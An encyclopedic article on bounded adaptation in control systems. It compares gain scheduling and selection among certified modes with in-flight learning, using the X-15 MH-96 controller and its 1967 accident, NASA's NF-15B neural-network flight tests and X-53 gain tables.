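# Bounded adaptation: selecting among certified behavior modes instead of learning in deployment

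## Adapting by selection instead of by learning

Bounded adaptation is a way to build systems that must work under changing conditions. Engineers prepare a limited set of settings, test each one before the system enters service, and let the system choose among them while it runs. The main alternative is learning in deployment, in which a system changes its own parameters as it runs, using the data it gathers.

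A *mode* is a fixed, fully specified setting. It is *certified* once engineers have shown before deployment, by proof, analysis or test to a stated standard, that it meets stated requirements within stated conditions. The *selector* chooses the active mode at run time, and may be a simple lookup table or a separate decision program. Much of the experience with this approach comes from aircraft. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reports that stored tables of controller settings were the most common form of adaptive flight control in use at the time, and that regulators have found such fixed sets easier to approve than software that learns in the air. Designers of AI agents face a related choice, complicated because an agent's behavior can shift with context even while its learned parameters stay frozen.

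### Why one fixed controller is often not enough

A household thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. This loop of measuring, comparing and correcting is called *feedback*. Engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as the heated building or an aircraft in flight, the *plant*.

Most controllers respond in proportion to the error, which is the desired value minus the measured one. In the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) write the simplest rule of this kind as $u = k e$, where $e$ is the error, $u$ is the command to the machinery, and $k$ is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller responds. If an aircraft's nose is 10 degrees below where it should be and the gain is 0.5, the controller moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, by 5 degrees.

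One fixed gain can tolerate considerable change in the plant. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise controller that speeds a car up from 25 to 30 meters per second, with the car's mass anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms. The same controller brings the car to the new speed within about five seconds at every mass. Engineers call this tolerance *robustness*, and where it suffices there is no reason to adapt.

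Aircraft strain it, because the effect of a control surface depends on how fast the air is moving. Faster air delivers more mass to the surface each second, and each kilogram of it carries more momentum, so speed counts twice. The resulting force is proportional to the *dynamic pressure*, which NASA defines as half the air density times the speed squared:

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$$

At equal density, doubling the speed quadruples the force, as Benson of NASA's Glenn center points out for lift and drag. A 5-degree elevator deflection therefore turns the nose four times as hard at 200 meters per second as at 100. The strength of the feedback loop is proportional to $qk$, so the gain $k$ should fall to a quarter to keep the response the same.

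A stripped-down calculation shows what happens if it does not. Suppose the controller makes one correction per step and each correction removes a fraction $a$ of the error, where $a$ is proportional to $qk$. The error after the next correction is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-a)\,e_n$$

Suppose engineers tune the gain at low speed so that $a = 0.6$. An error of 10 degrees shrinks to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64. If the aircraft doubles its speed with the gain unchanged, $a$ becomes 2.4. Each correction overshoots by more than the previous error: 10 degrees becomes −14, then 19.6, then about −27. Tuning the gain at high speed prevents this growth but leaves $a$ at 0.15 at low speed, where more than 6 of the 10 degrees remain after three corrections.

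The runaway case is *unstable*. In Åström and Murray's definition, a resting state is stable if the system stays near it whenever it starts near enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also settles back to it. Computing every possible trajectory to check this is impractical for most plants, so engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure of distance from the desired state that is zero at that state and positive everywhere else. If its value always falls as the system moves, the system must be settling, whatever path it takes. If the value merely stays constant, the system may never settle. A frictionless pendulum, for example, has constant energy, so it remains near the bottom of its swing but never comes to rest there.

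In the aircraft example, we can use the squared error $V = e^2$ (V is the customary symbol and does not stand for speed). Each correction multiplies $V$ by $(1-a)^2$, which is less than one exactly when $a$ is between 0 and 2. This inequality is enough to prove stability for every starting error. Proofs for real aircraft are harder because they must also account for inertia and natural damping, which the example omits.

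The inequality also limits the range of speeds that a single gain can cover. A gain that gives $a = 0.3$ at one speed gives 1.2 at twice that speed, and both are stable. Over a fivefold range of speed, however, dynamic pressure varies by a factor of 25. Keeping $a$ below 2 at the highest speed then forces it below 0.08 at the lowest, where each correction removes less than 8 percent of the error. An aircraft's *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes in which it is approved to fly, may be so wide that any single gain is either dangerously unstable at high speed or too weak to be useful at low speed.

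### Learning and selection side by side

Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a controller. In the example there is only one, the gain; a real flight controller has many. Under learning in deployment, an update rule driven by operating data changes $\theta$ as the system runs:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + g(\theta_n, \text{data}_n)$$

The designers choose the rule $g$ and perhaps limits on $\theta$, but not the values $\theta$ will take. Åström (1985), in *Adaptive Control*, describes the method as monitoring the plant's response continuously and modifying the control law, and argues that it can handle uncertainties that a fixed high-gain controller cannot.

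Under selection, the designers write down the values themselves, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_N$, and at every moment

$$\theta(t) = \theta_i \ \text{ for some } i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(t)\,\theta_i \ \text{ with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

The left-hand form picks one entry from the list. The right-hand form blends entries, for example when the current airspeed falls between two rows of a table. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a blend always stays within the region that the listed settings span. For example, mixing gains of 1 and 0.25 always gives a gain between them. But a blend is a new setting, so tests of the listed settings do not automatically cover it.

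Either method can find the right gain for the aircraft that has just doubled its speed. A selector reads the airspeed and looks up the gain in a table, which gives a quarter of the old value. A learning controller needs no airspeed reading. It was designed so that each correction would leave 40 percent of the error. Suppose a correction has just turned an error of 10 degrees into −13.2, which would have been −14 without a gust. The update rule estimates that $a$ is 2.32 instead of the intended 0.6, so it multiplies the gain by 0.6/2.32, or about 0.26. It would make a similar adjustment if a damaged tail had caused the error and the airspeed had not changed.

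That generality becomes a problem once the aircraft is flying steadily, because the errors are then tiny compared with the sensor noise. If noise makes the measured error go from 0.02 to 0.05 degrees, the same rule reverses the sign of the gain, as if the last correction had made things worse. Practical rules take smaller steps, but they still face the underlying difficulty that a controller gathers little information about the plant while keeping it steady. Jacklin describes two remedies. One is to disturb the plant deliberately so that the data stay informative, which makes control less steady. The other is to turn learning off while the error is small. Jacklin considers both the effect of noise and such ad hoc fixes hard to verify by analysis.

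In both methods, the controller's parameters change during flight. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguish the methods by where the new values come from. An adaptive controller uses live feedback about its own performance to refine its parameters. They class a controller that looks up values by airspeed and temperature as non-adaptive, because it is "merely indexing parameters" that engineers worked out in advance. Jacklin, however, calls the same lookup method partially adaptive.

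A controller that uses performance feedback to choose from a finite set lies between the two. In *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse describe a supervisor that compares the plant's measured output with the predictions of several candidate models, then switches to the controller designed for the model that has predicted best over some time. In the aircraft example, a low-speed model would have predicted an error of 4 degrees after the correction, and a high-speed model −14. The measured error of −13.2 is closer to the high-speed prediction, so the supervisor installs the high-speed gain. That gain is exactly one quarter of the old one, not 0.26 of it.

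The FAA study's wording supports classing the supervisor as either adaptive control or selection. The supervisor uses live performance data, which the study associates with adaptive control, but it only picks parameters from a list and never refines them. For testing purposes it belongs with selection, because the parameters stay on the list whatever the data look like. Its selector is harder to check than a table, though, because its choice depends on a period of recent history, while a table's depends only on the current airspeed.

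Selection also allows machine learning during design, provided that the learning stops before certification begins. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a neural network to work out an aircraft's fuel level from its tank sensors, which had previously required a very large lookup table. The companies checked the network against separate data, proved bounds on its behavior between the test points, and then froze it. After that, it raised much the same safety questions as any conventional component.

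A list of behavior modes has the practical advantage that engineers can check each one. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that a learning controller has infinitely many possible parameter values even within tight limits, so nobody can show by review, test or conventional analysis that it meets its requirements under all of them. Testers also struggle to say what the correct output of a test should be, since it depends on what the controller has learned so far. When the team chose an example for their study, they excluded table-based controllers because these have only a few predetermined states and existing verification methods already covered them.

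Selection removes only the uncertainty about which parameters will be running. Each mode still has to handle infinitely many combinations of speed, attitude and wind, and showing that it is safe across them takes as much work as it does for any fixed controller. Selection also adds a selector and transitions between modes, which a fixed controller doesn't have.

### Four things to show

Let $S_i$ be the set of conditions in which engineers have shown mode $i$ to be safe. To show that the whole system is safe, they then have to answer four questions.

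- **Is each mode safe?** Mode $i$ must meet its requirements throughout $S_i$.
- **Is each transition safe?** A change from mode $i$ to mode $j$, or a long run of such changes, must not push the plant out of the conditions that $S_j$ allows.
- **Is the selector right?** Mode $i$ may be active only while the actual conditions lie in $S_i$.
- **Do the modes cover what the system will meet?** Every condition that arises must lie in at least one of the sets.

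Evidence is easiest to get for individual modes. Jacklin explains that at any constant flight condition, a table-based controller is a classical controller, and engineers can verify its stored gains there by simulation and flight test, using methods they have used for decades.

A system can become unstable when it changes between modes that are each safe on their own. *Gain Scheduling*, lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström from Lund University, presents an example that Shamma and Athans published in 1991. The plant behaves like a weight on a spring whose stiffness can vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times its middle value, and the controller's settings follow the stiffness exactly. At any constant stiffness, the system responds quickly and smoothly, and the response is the same for every value. But if the stiffness rises and falls about twice in each natural swing of the weight, the oscillations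 grow without limit, because the timing adds energy to the motion, much as a child pumps a swing. Tests at constant stiffness could not reveal this. The slides cite several theorems showing that the results for constant conditions still hold if the conditions change slowly enough, so a safety argument needs a limit on the rate of change as well as a list of safe settings.

A system with good modes can also fail because its selector picks the wrong one. Suppose both gains in the aircraft example are certified, each for its own speed, and the airspeed sensor sticks at the lower reading while the aircraft accelerates to twice that speed. The selector keeps the low-speed gain, $a$ becomes 2.4, and the aircraft diverges. A supervisor that selects modes by measured performance would catch this fault, but it needs time to gather evidence, and it can misclassify a gust as a change in the plant.

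Making a selector respond faster tends to make transitions riskier. Hespanha and colleagues prove stability for their supervisor from four properties that correspond roughly to the four questions, and they find that two of these properties conflict. The supervisor should switch promptly to whichever model currently predicts best, but too much switching can destabilize the system even when every controller is sound. Adding modes makes the problem worse. Four modes allow 12 different transitions and twenty allow 380, although a design that permits transitions only between neighboring modes has far fewer to check.

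Selection is weakest in its coverage. Hespanha and colleagues require at least one satisfactory controller for every *admissible* version of the plant, and the designer decides what is admissible. Jacklin judges that a fine enough grid of stored settings can handle virtually any set of flight conditions defined in advance. Damage and loss of control are harder to cover. A control surface can fail to any degree, in any combination with other failures and at any attitude, and Jacklin concludes that specifying such cases would take infinite sets of conditions. For example, a table indexed by airspeed has no row for an aircraft that has lost part of its tail. A learning controller might find a workable gain for that aircraft, if it converges before the aircraft is beyond recovery.

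## Controllers that adjusted themselves in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its engine could carry it above 350,000 feet or past six times the speed of sound. At the top of a high flight, the control surfaces had almost no air to push against. Minutes later, during descent, dynamic pressure rose steeply, and the controller needed a different gain as it rose.

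The X-15 program had three aircraft. On two of them, the pilot could adapt the controller by selecting among fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a controller that set its own gains in flight. Minneapolis-Honeywell originally developed the MH-96 for the Dyna-Soar, a planned Air Force spaceplane. The Air Force had paid for early studies of such "self-adaptive" control and had tried it on F-94 and F-101 fighters.

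### How the MH-96 found its gain

The designers wanted the aircraft to respond to the stick in the same way at every speed. The MH-96 passed the pilot's command through a simple electronic model of the desired response, subtracted the aircraft's actual turning rate, and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. If that gain is high enough, the aircraft follows the model closely whatever its aerodynamics. If it is too high, the loop oscillates. The MH-96 therefore searched continuously for the *critical gain*, the highest value that was still stable, in four steps:

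1. A filter passed only the part of the controller's output near the frequency at which the loop would begin to oscillate. This frequency lay above the aircraft's natural frequency and below that of its slowest structural vibration.
2. A rectifier turned the oscillation into a steady voltage proportional to its size.
3. A circuit subtracted a fixed set point from that voltage.
4. A motor lowered the gain if the result was positive and raised it if the result was negative.

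With $\delta$ for the controller's output, $F$ for the filter and $s$ for the set point, the signal that drove the motor was

$$y = |F(\delta)| - s$$

When dynamic pressure rose in flight, an oscillation in the MH-96 grew past the set point, and the motor turned the gain down until the oscillation shrank. The MH-96 therefore needed no table of gains by airspeed.

The X-15's adaptive control system flew 65 times. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the aircraft responded almost the same way wherever its control surfaces were effective, and that engineers could design the system without accurate aerodynamic data. Pilots rated X-15-3, which carried the system, about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight. They preferred it at low dynamic pressure, especially during re-entry, when its high gain damped out swings before the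 air thickened. The fixed-gain aircraft were often still swinging when the deceleration built up. One pilot wrote that the system left time to cross-check instruments and even to sightsee.

Thompson and Welsh were less impressed in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. They pointed out that the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and that designers could schedule the gain or switch among several fixed levels where one was not enough. They questioned whether the operational aircraft already flying with adaptive systems needed them. They did find one striking advantage on the X-15 simulator, where the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling after engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided.

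The MH-96 was vulnerable because it set its gain based on the measured size of one oscillation. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and brisk stick movements all produce some signal at the filter's frequency, so each could change that measurement and push the gain below its critical value. This happened on every flight and usually did no harm.

Errors in the other direction were more dangerous. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limit, making the small telltale oscillation vanish from the output. The gain then climbed past the critical value, the loop became unstable, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, in a self-sustaining oscillation called a *limit cycle*. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up their full range of movement. NASA reports that this briefly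 left the pilot with no roll control on two flights.

### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on a planned climb to 250,000 feet. The right wingtip pod held an experimental probe that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. According to the second-by-second timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the probe's motor began arcing one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

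The noise held the MH-96 gains down. Thompson and Welsh explain that this would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, but the gains also governed the small thrusters that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. The system armed the thrusters when the average gain rose past the 90 percent level and disarmed them when it fell below 60 percent, because a high gain normally meant thin air. With the gains low, the thrusters stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed that they were off. The selector failed because it used the gain to determine the flight condition, and the noise had corrupted the gain.

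The aircraft had meanwhile begun to drift to the right. Adams had switched the main attitude instrument to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally for precision tasks. When he took manual control of the thrusters, he seems to have read the instrument as if it were still in its normal mode, and his inputs turned the nose further off course. X-15-3 was flying sideways as it descended through about 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin.

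The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later near 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. Adams's large control inputs and the fast rotation had masked the oscillation that the gain changer relied on, and the gains had climbed to their maximum. The pitch gain should have come down as the aircraft fell into denser air, but a limit cycle set in within seconds and left no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

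Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, make the controller central to their explanation. They rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions, connected it to a computer model of the aircraft, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, dived, spun and entered a limit cycle, much as X-15-3 had. Adams recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure and finished the maneuver. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

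That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The model had an engine and tail surfaces but no thrusters or cockpit display, and an automatic loop replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the disarmed thrusters and the misread instrument. It also replaced the noise that upset the gain changer with an assumed loss of tail effectiveness. The simulation does show that the MH-96 could not cope with a large, sudden fault in one surface, and that a later design could.

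Barshi and colleagues start earlier in the chain of events, blaming managers for not requiring environmental tests of the probe, and the aircraft's designers and ground controllers for not alerting Adams to the malfunctions. Ground control kept saying the flight looked good after Adams had reported two warning lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. They judge that aborting the mission at that stage would very likely have saved the aircraft. They still attribute the final breakup to the MH-96's limit cycle, which Adams could probably have prevented by disengaging the system. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise trace the loss to interacting electrical, flight control and instrument failures, using reconstructed flight data. This account fits the evidence better than one that starts with adaptation. Thompson and Welsh had similarly concluded that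 adaptation was not the only cause, but they could not absolve it, since it was meant to work despite such practical complications.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA continued to work on adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15. Engineers re-examined the accident alongside a 2013 flight-test campaign for the rocket's controller (NASA, 2015).

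### A learning rule with a stability proof

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. Theorists later proved stability for a family of designs called *model reference adaptive control*. Like the MH-96, these designs compare the plant with a model of the desired response, but their designers derive the learning rule from a Lyapunov function.

The simplest case has one unknown number. Let $x$ be the aircraft's turning rate, $u$ the controller's command, and $a$ an unknown property of the plant, with a prime marking the rate of change over time. The plant, the reference model and the controller are

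$$x' = ax + u, \qquad x_m' = -m x_m + m r, \qquad u = -kx + m r$$

where $r$ is the pilot's command and $m > 0$ sets how quickly the model responds. If the gain $k$ equaled $k^* = a + m$, the plant would behave exactly like the model, but nobody knows $a$. So the controller adjusts $k$ from the tracking error $e = x - x_m$ by the rule $k' = \gamma e x$, where $\gamma > 0$ sets the speed of learning.

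To check stability, take as the Lyapunov function a sum of two squares, one for the tracking error and one for the error in the gain:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}$$

Subtracting the model from the plant gives $e' = -me - (k-k^*)x$. The rate of change of $V$ is then

$$V' = -me^2 - (k-k^*)ex + (k-k^*)ex = -me^2$$

The designers chose the learning rule so that the terms with the unknown $k^*$ cancel. $V$ can never rise, so the error and the gain stay bounded. The tracking error goes to zero for any bounded command, although the gain need not reach $k^*$.

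The proof assumes that the equations describe the plant exactly, with no wind and no delay. Suppose $a = 0$ and the pilot commands nothing, so the model stays at rest and $e = x$. Now add a constant push $d$, such as a steady wind:

$$x' = -kx + d, \qquad k' = \gamma x^2$$

The calculation now gives $V' = -mx^2 + xd$, which is positive whenever $x$ lies between 0 and $d/m$, so the guarantee fails where the error is small. The controller holds $x$ near $d/k$, which is never zero, so the gain $k$ keeps growing, a problem engineers call *parameter drift*. The growth rate is about $\gamma d^2/k^2$. With $\gamma = d = 1$ and a small starting gain, $k^3$ grows roughly as $3t$.

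Drift alone does no harm in this example, but a real loop has delays. If each correction takes effect 0.1 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds $\pi/(2 \times 0.1)$, or about 15.7. The gain reaches that value after roughly 1,290 seconds, or 21 minutes. Until then performance seems to improve, with $x$ falling to about 0.1 after 333 seconds and 0.064 just before the loop becomes unstable. The loop then oscillates, which increases $x^2$ and makes the rule raise the gain even faster. The MH-96, by contrast, was designed to lower its gain when the loop oscillated.

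One standard fix is a *dead zone*, which stops learning while the error is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 stops the gain at 10, safely below 15.7. But to choose the threshold, designers have to know how large the disturbance will be. If $d$ were 2 instead of 1, the gain would have to reach 20 before the error fell to 0.1, and the loop would fail before then, after about 323 seconds.

Another fix is to bound the parameters. Capping the gain at 10 prevents this failure however strong the wind is, but a cap also limits what the controller can correct. Under a cautious cap of 5, the controller could not stabilize a damaged plant with $a = 6$, because $k$ has to exceed $a$. When there are many parameters, designers often use *projection*, in which the algorithm removes only the outward part of any update that would carry the parameters out of an approved region. The cancellation argument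 still holds if the region is convex (it has no dents or holes) and contains the ideal parameters.

The redesign by Dydek and colleagues has a bound of this general kind, which pulls the parameters back once they grow too large. It also estimates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators at their limits, and excludes that part from learning. This protection is relevant because saturated signals had kept the MH-96's gain changer from working correctly on its last flight. The learning part is built on top of a table of fixed gains for ten points along the planned trajectory. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, call their later version both gain-scheduled and adaptive. The controller that survived the simulated failure was thus a hybrid that selected fixed gains for the conditions its designers expected and used learning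 for the rest.

### A neural network and a frozen tail surface

NASA tested a similar combination in flight in 2006 on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft follow a reference model, and three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections. Each network was a weighted sum of signals such as tracking errors and commands, and a learning rule changed the weights during flight. The designers included both dead zones and weight limits. A separate flight-critical processor held further limits and safety monitors.

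Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that when software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable horizontal tail surfaces, pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, with ratings below 4 considered satisfactory.

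With no failure, the ratings were 2 and 3. With the stabilator frozen and the networks off, one pilot gave a 6 and a 5 on the first attempt but two 3s on a later flight with the same failure. The pilots had adapted, unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This left the networks little room to improve the ratings, and they did not improve them consistently.

The networks helped in pitch. In one test they cut the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency, and the pilot found the aircraft less sluggish. But they made roll control worse. The other pilot experienced a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging, and rated roll control 7 in two of three tests.

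Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch commands. A larger value of another weight, in the roll network, would have offset this effect, but that weight barely moved because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The designers had set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw in simulated maneuvers without a failure, to stop the networks from reacting to small errors and drifting. One of the pitch weights also reached its limit, another protection against drift, and this may have held back the improvement in pitch.

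Adaptation also makes such a system harder to approve. Without it, all three versions of the frozen stabilator gave the aircraft essentially the same response. Once the controller adapted, the response depended on its weights, which depended on how the pilot had flown. Two pilots with the same failure ended up with different controllers, one of which was prone to oscillation.

### An aircraft made unstable on purpose

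A second experiment produced a clearer benefit. The NF-15B had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that moved automatically with the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Engineers changed the multiplier on that movement from its normal value of 1 to increasingly negative values, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports two measures of how close the control loop came to instability. The *gain margin* in this test is how far, in decibels, the loop's strength could fall before the aircraft went out of control. The *phase margin* is how much extra lag, in degrees of an oscillation cycle, the loop could tolerate.

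| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, networks off | Gain margin, networks on | Phase margin, networks off | Phase margin, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

At a multiplier of −1.50, an 18 percent drop in loop strength would have destabilized the aircraft with the networks off. With them on, the aircraft could tolerate a drop of about 44 percent. For the mildest change, adaptation made almost no difference.

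These margins describe the controller at one stage of its learning. To calculate them, Bosworth held the weights at their average over the test maneuver, but in flight the weights did not settle, especially after the larger changes. When the pilot repeated the maneuver at −1.50, the networks strengthened the loop further. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the margin against too strong a loop shrank, and signs of a resonance appeared. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule responded only to tracking error, so the lost margin could not affect it until oscillations began. This resembles the 21-minute example, except that here the weights had a limit.

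The case for learning in flight rests mainly on damage and other changes that nobody prepared a mode for. Bosworth cites a 1984 accident in which a crew changed the sweep of a B-1A bomber's wings without moving fuel to rebalance the aircraft, which made it too unstable for its controller to handle. Designers could add a mode for that mismatch once they had thought of it, but the NF-15B's networks responded to a frozen tail surface and to a destabilized airframe without any information about which had occurred. For an aircraft that has lost nearly all its stability margin, an untested gain may be a risk worth taking. On an intact aircraft, learning brings little benefit and exposes every flight to drift, so the designer still has to decide when it may begin, and the NF-15B's dead zones show that this decision is easy to get wrong.

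## Gain scheduling: looking up and interpolating settings

Gain scheduling is the table-based form of bounded adaptation. The controller uses a *scheduling variable*, a measured quantity such as airspeed or altitude, to look up its stored gains. Unlike the MH-96, it does not infer its gains from its own behavior, so they cannot drift. Its safety depends on good settings between table rows, conditions that change slowly enough, and a correct reading of the scheduling variable.

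### From flight conditions to a table

Lavretsky (2026), in *Control of Flight*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Cover the flight envelope with a dense set of *trim points*, conditions in which the forces on the aircraft balance and it flies steadily.
2. *Linearize* the aircraft at each point, which means replacing its curved equations with straight-line approximations that hold for small departures from that condition.
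3. Design a fixed controller for each point.
4. Interpolate between the controllers according to the measured flight condition.

The X-53 provides numbers for an example. It was an F/A-18 fighter that NASA and the US Air Force fitted with more flexible wings, to test whether twisting the wings could help to roll the aircraft. After linearization, its rolling motion at supersonic speed follows

$$p' = L_p\,p + L_\delta\,\delta$$

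where $p$ is the roll rate and $\delta$ is the angle of a flap on the wing's leading edge. $L_p$ describes the natural damping of the roll, and $L_\delta$ the effect of the flap. Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Linear Parameter Varying Control for the X-53 Active Aeroelastic Wing*, list both numbers for four altitudes and three speeds, with the flap's effect rescaled for their study.

Take the simple controller $\delta = k(r-p)$, where $r$ is the roll rate that the pilot wants. Substituting it into the equation shows that disturbances die away at the rate $\lambda = L_\delta k - L_p$ per second. To get $\lambda = 2$ at every altitude, engineers would store $k = (2 + L_p)/L_\delta$. At Mach 1.1, or 1.1 times the speed of sound, the table is:

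| Altitude | $L_p$ | $L_\delta$ | Stored gain $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ft | −0.565 | 1.292 | 1.11 |
| 15,000 ft | −0.542 | 0.931 | 1.57 |
| 20,000 ft | −0.517 | 0.603 | 2.46 |
| 25,000 ft | −0.503 | 0.306 | 4.90 |

The flap loses three quarters of its effect between the lowest and highest rows, and the gain rises to compensate. At 22,500 feet the controller averages the two nearest gains and gets 3.68. If the aircraft's coefficients also lie halfway between those rows, the right gain is 3.28, and the interpolated gain makes the response about 9 percent too fast. That error is harmless here, but nobody designed or tested a gain of 3.68. With only the 10,000- and 25,000-foot rows in the table, the same calculation at 17,500 feet gives a response 42 percent too fast. Interpolation can do worse with more complicated controllers, because a blend of two stable controllers may be unstable.

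A finer table reduces these errors. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification*, a 2026 paper on a small four-rotor drone, uses 30 design points for a single scheduling variable, the response time of the drone's actuators. The drone's overshoot after a sudden command stayed between 4.71 and 4.99 percent at all 30 points.

Each additional scheduling variable multiplies the number of designs. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Generic Urban Air Mobility* (2026) describes an air taxi controller whose gains depend on airspeed, climb rate and turn rate, so ten values of each would require 1,000 designs. The spacecraft in *Singularity-Free Spacecraft Attitude Control Using Variable-Speed Control Moment Gyroscopes* (2016) steers with four gyroscopes and has 18 changing quantities, so eight values of each would require $8^{18}$ designs,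 or about 18 quadrillion. Gain scheduling is practical only when a few measurable variables account for most of the change in the plant.

### What tests at fixed conditions leave out

Designers treat the scheduling variable as a constant while they design and test each controller. They replace the constant with a live measurement only at the end, as *Gain-Scheduled Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025) explains. Engineers call the earlier tests *frozen* because the flight condition doesn't change during them.

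Seiler and colleagues designed a scheduled controller for the X-53 and calculated its stability margins with altitude and speed frozen at each of 12 combinations. Military aircraft normally need a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The controller had at least 21.3 decibels and 65.9 degrees at all 12. Each margin applies to small motions around steady flight at a single altitude and speed.

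Naäman's *Robustness measures in the nonlinear domain* lists the traditional advice for ensuring that such results apply: the system should vary slowly, the scheduling variable should capture the plant's nonlinearity, and the aircraft should stay close to its trim points. Engineers had much success with these rules before theorists made their limits precise in the 1990s.

The X-53 data show that altitude alone does not capture the nonlinearity. Suppose engineers scheduled the gain only on altitude and stored the values for Mach 1.1. At 25,000 feet and Mach 1.3, the flap is 72 percent more effective than at Mach 1.1, and the response would be 46 percent too fast. The table therefore needs Mach number as well as altitude.

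*Gain-Scheduled Missile Autopilot Design Using Linear Parameter Varying Transformations* (Shamma and Cloutier, 1993) uses "slowly" to mean slowly compared with the response of the controlled system. The spring with changing stiffness in Shamma's earlier example with Athans did not meet that condition.

The two pieces of advice can conflict. A missile's behavior depends strongly on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, so designers often schedule on that angle. But it changes very quickly in the last seconds before impact. Shamma and Cloutier had formulas for how slow is slow enough, but expected them to be too cautious. Their control loop responded at about 120 radians per second, and they thought it might tolerate changes in angle of attack of the same order. They wanted extensive simulation, a less cautious stability test or a different scheduling method to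 settle the question. Their missile's feedback gains did not need a table, because the controller they designed for zero angle of attack worked across the whole ±20 degree range.

### Hidden coupling

Replacing a constant with a live measurement also changes the controller itself. Suppose a controller holds a vehicle's speed $y$ near a target $r$ by applying the force

$$u = k(y)\,(r-y)$$

In a frozen test the gain is a constant, so a small increase in speed changes the force at the rate $-k$. In operation, the same increase also moves the lookup to a different place in the table:

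$$\frac{du}{dy} = -k(y) + \frac{dk}{dy}\,(r-y)$$

The second part is a *hidden coupling term*. It is zero where the gain is constant or the error is zero, but elsewhere it makes the controller differ from the one engineers tested.

The difference can reverse the controller's effect. Suppose the vehicle pushes against a constant load of 4 units, with a target speed of 14. At a speed of 10, the gain is 1 and the force is exactly 4, so the vehicle is in balance. Then a gust raises the speed to 10.1. With the gain frozen at 1, the force falls to 3.9 and the vehicle slows down again. But if the stored gain rises by 0.3 per unit of speed, the controller looks up 1.03 and applies 4.017, so the vehicle speeds up further. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (2019) describes this kind of instability as a well-known drawback of designing at separate points, and refers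 to a worked example in Rugh and Shamma's survey, *Research on gain scheduling* (2000).

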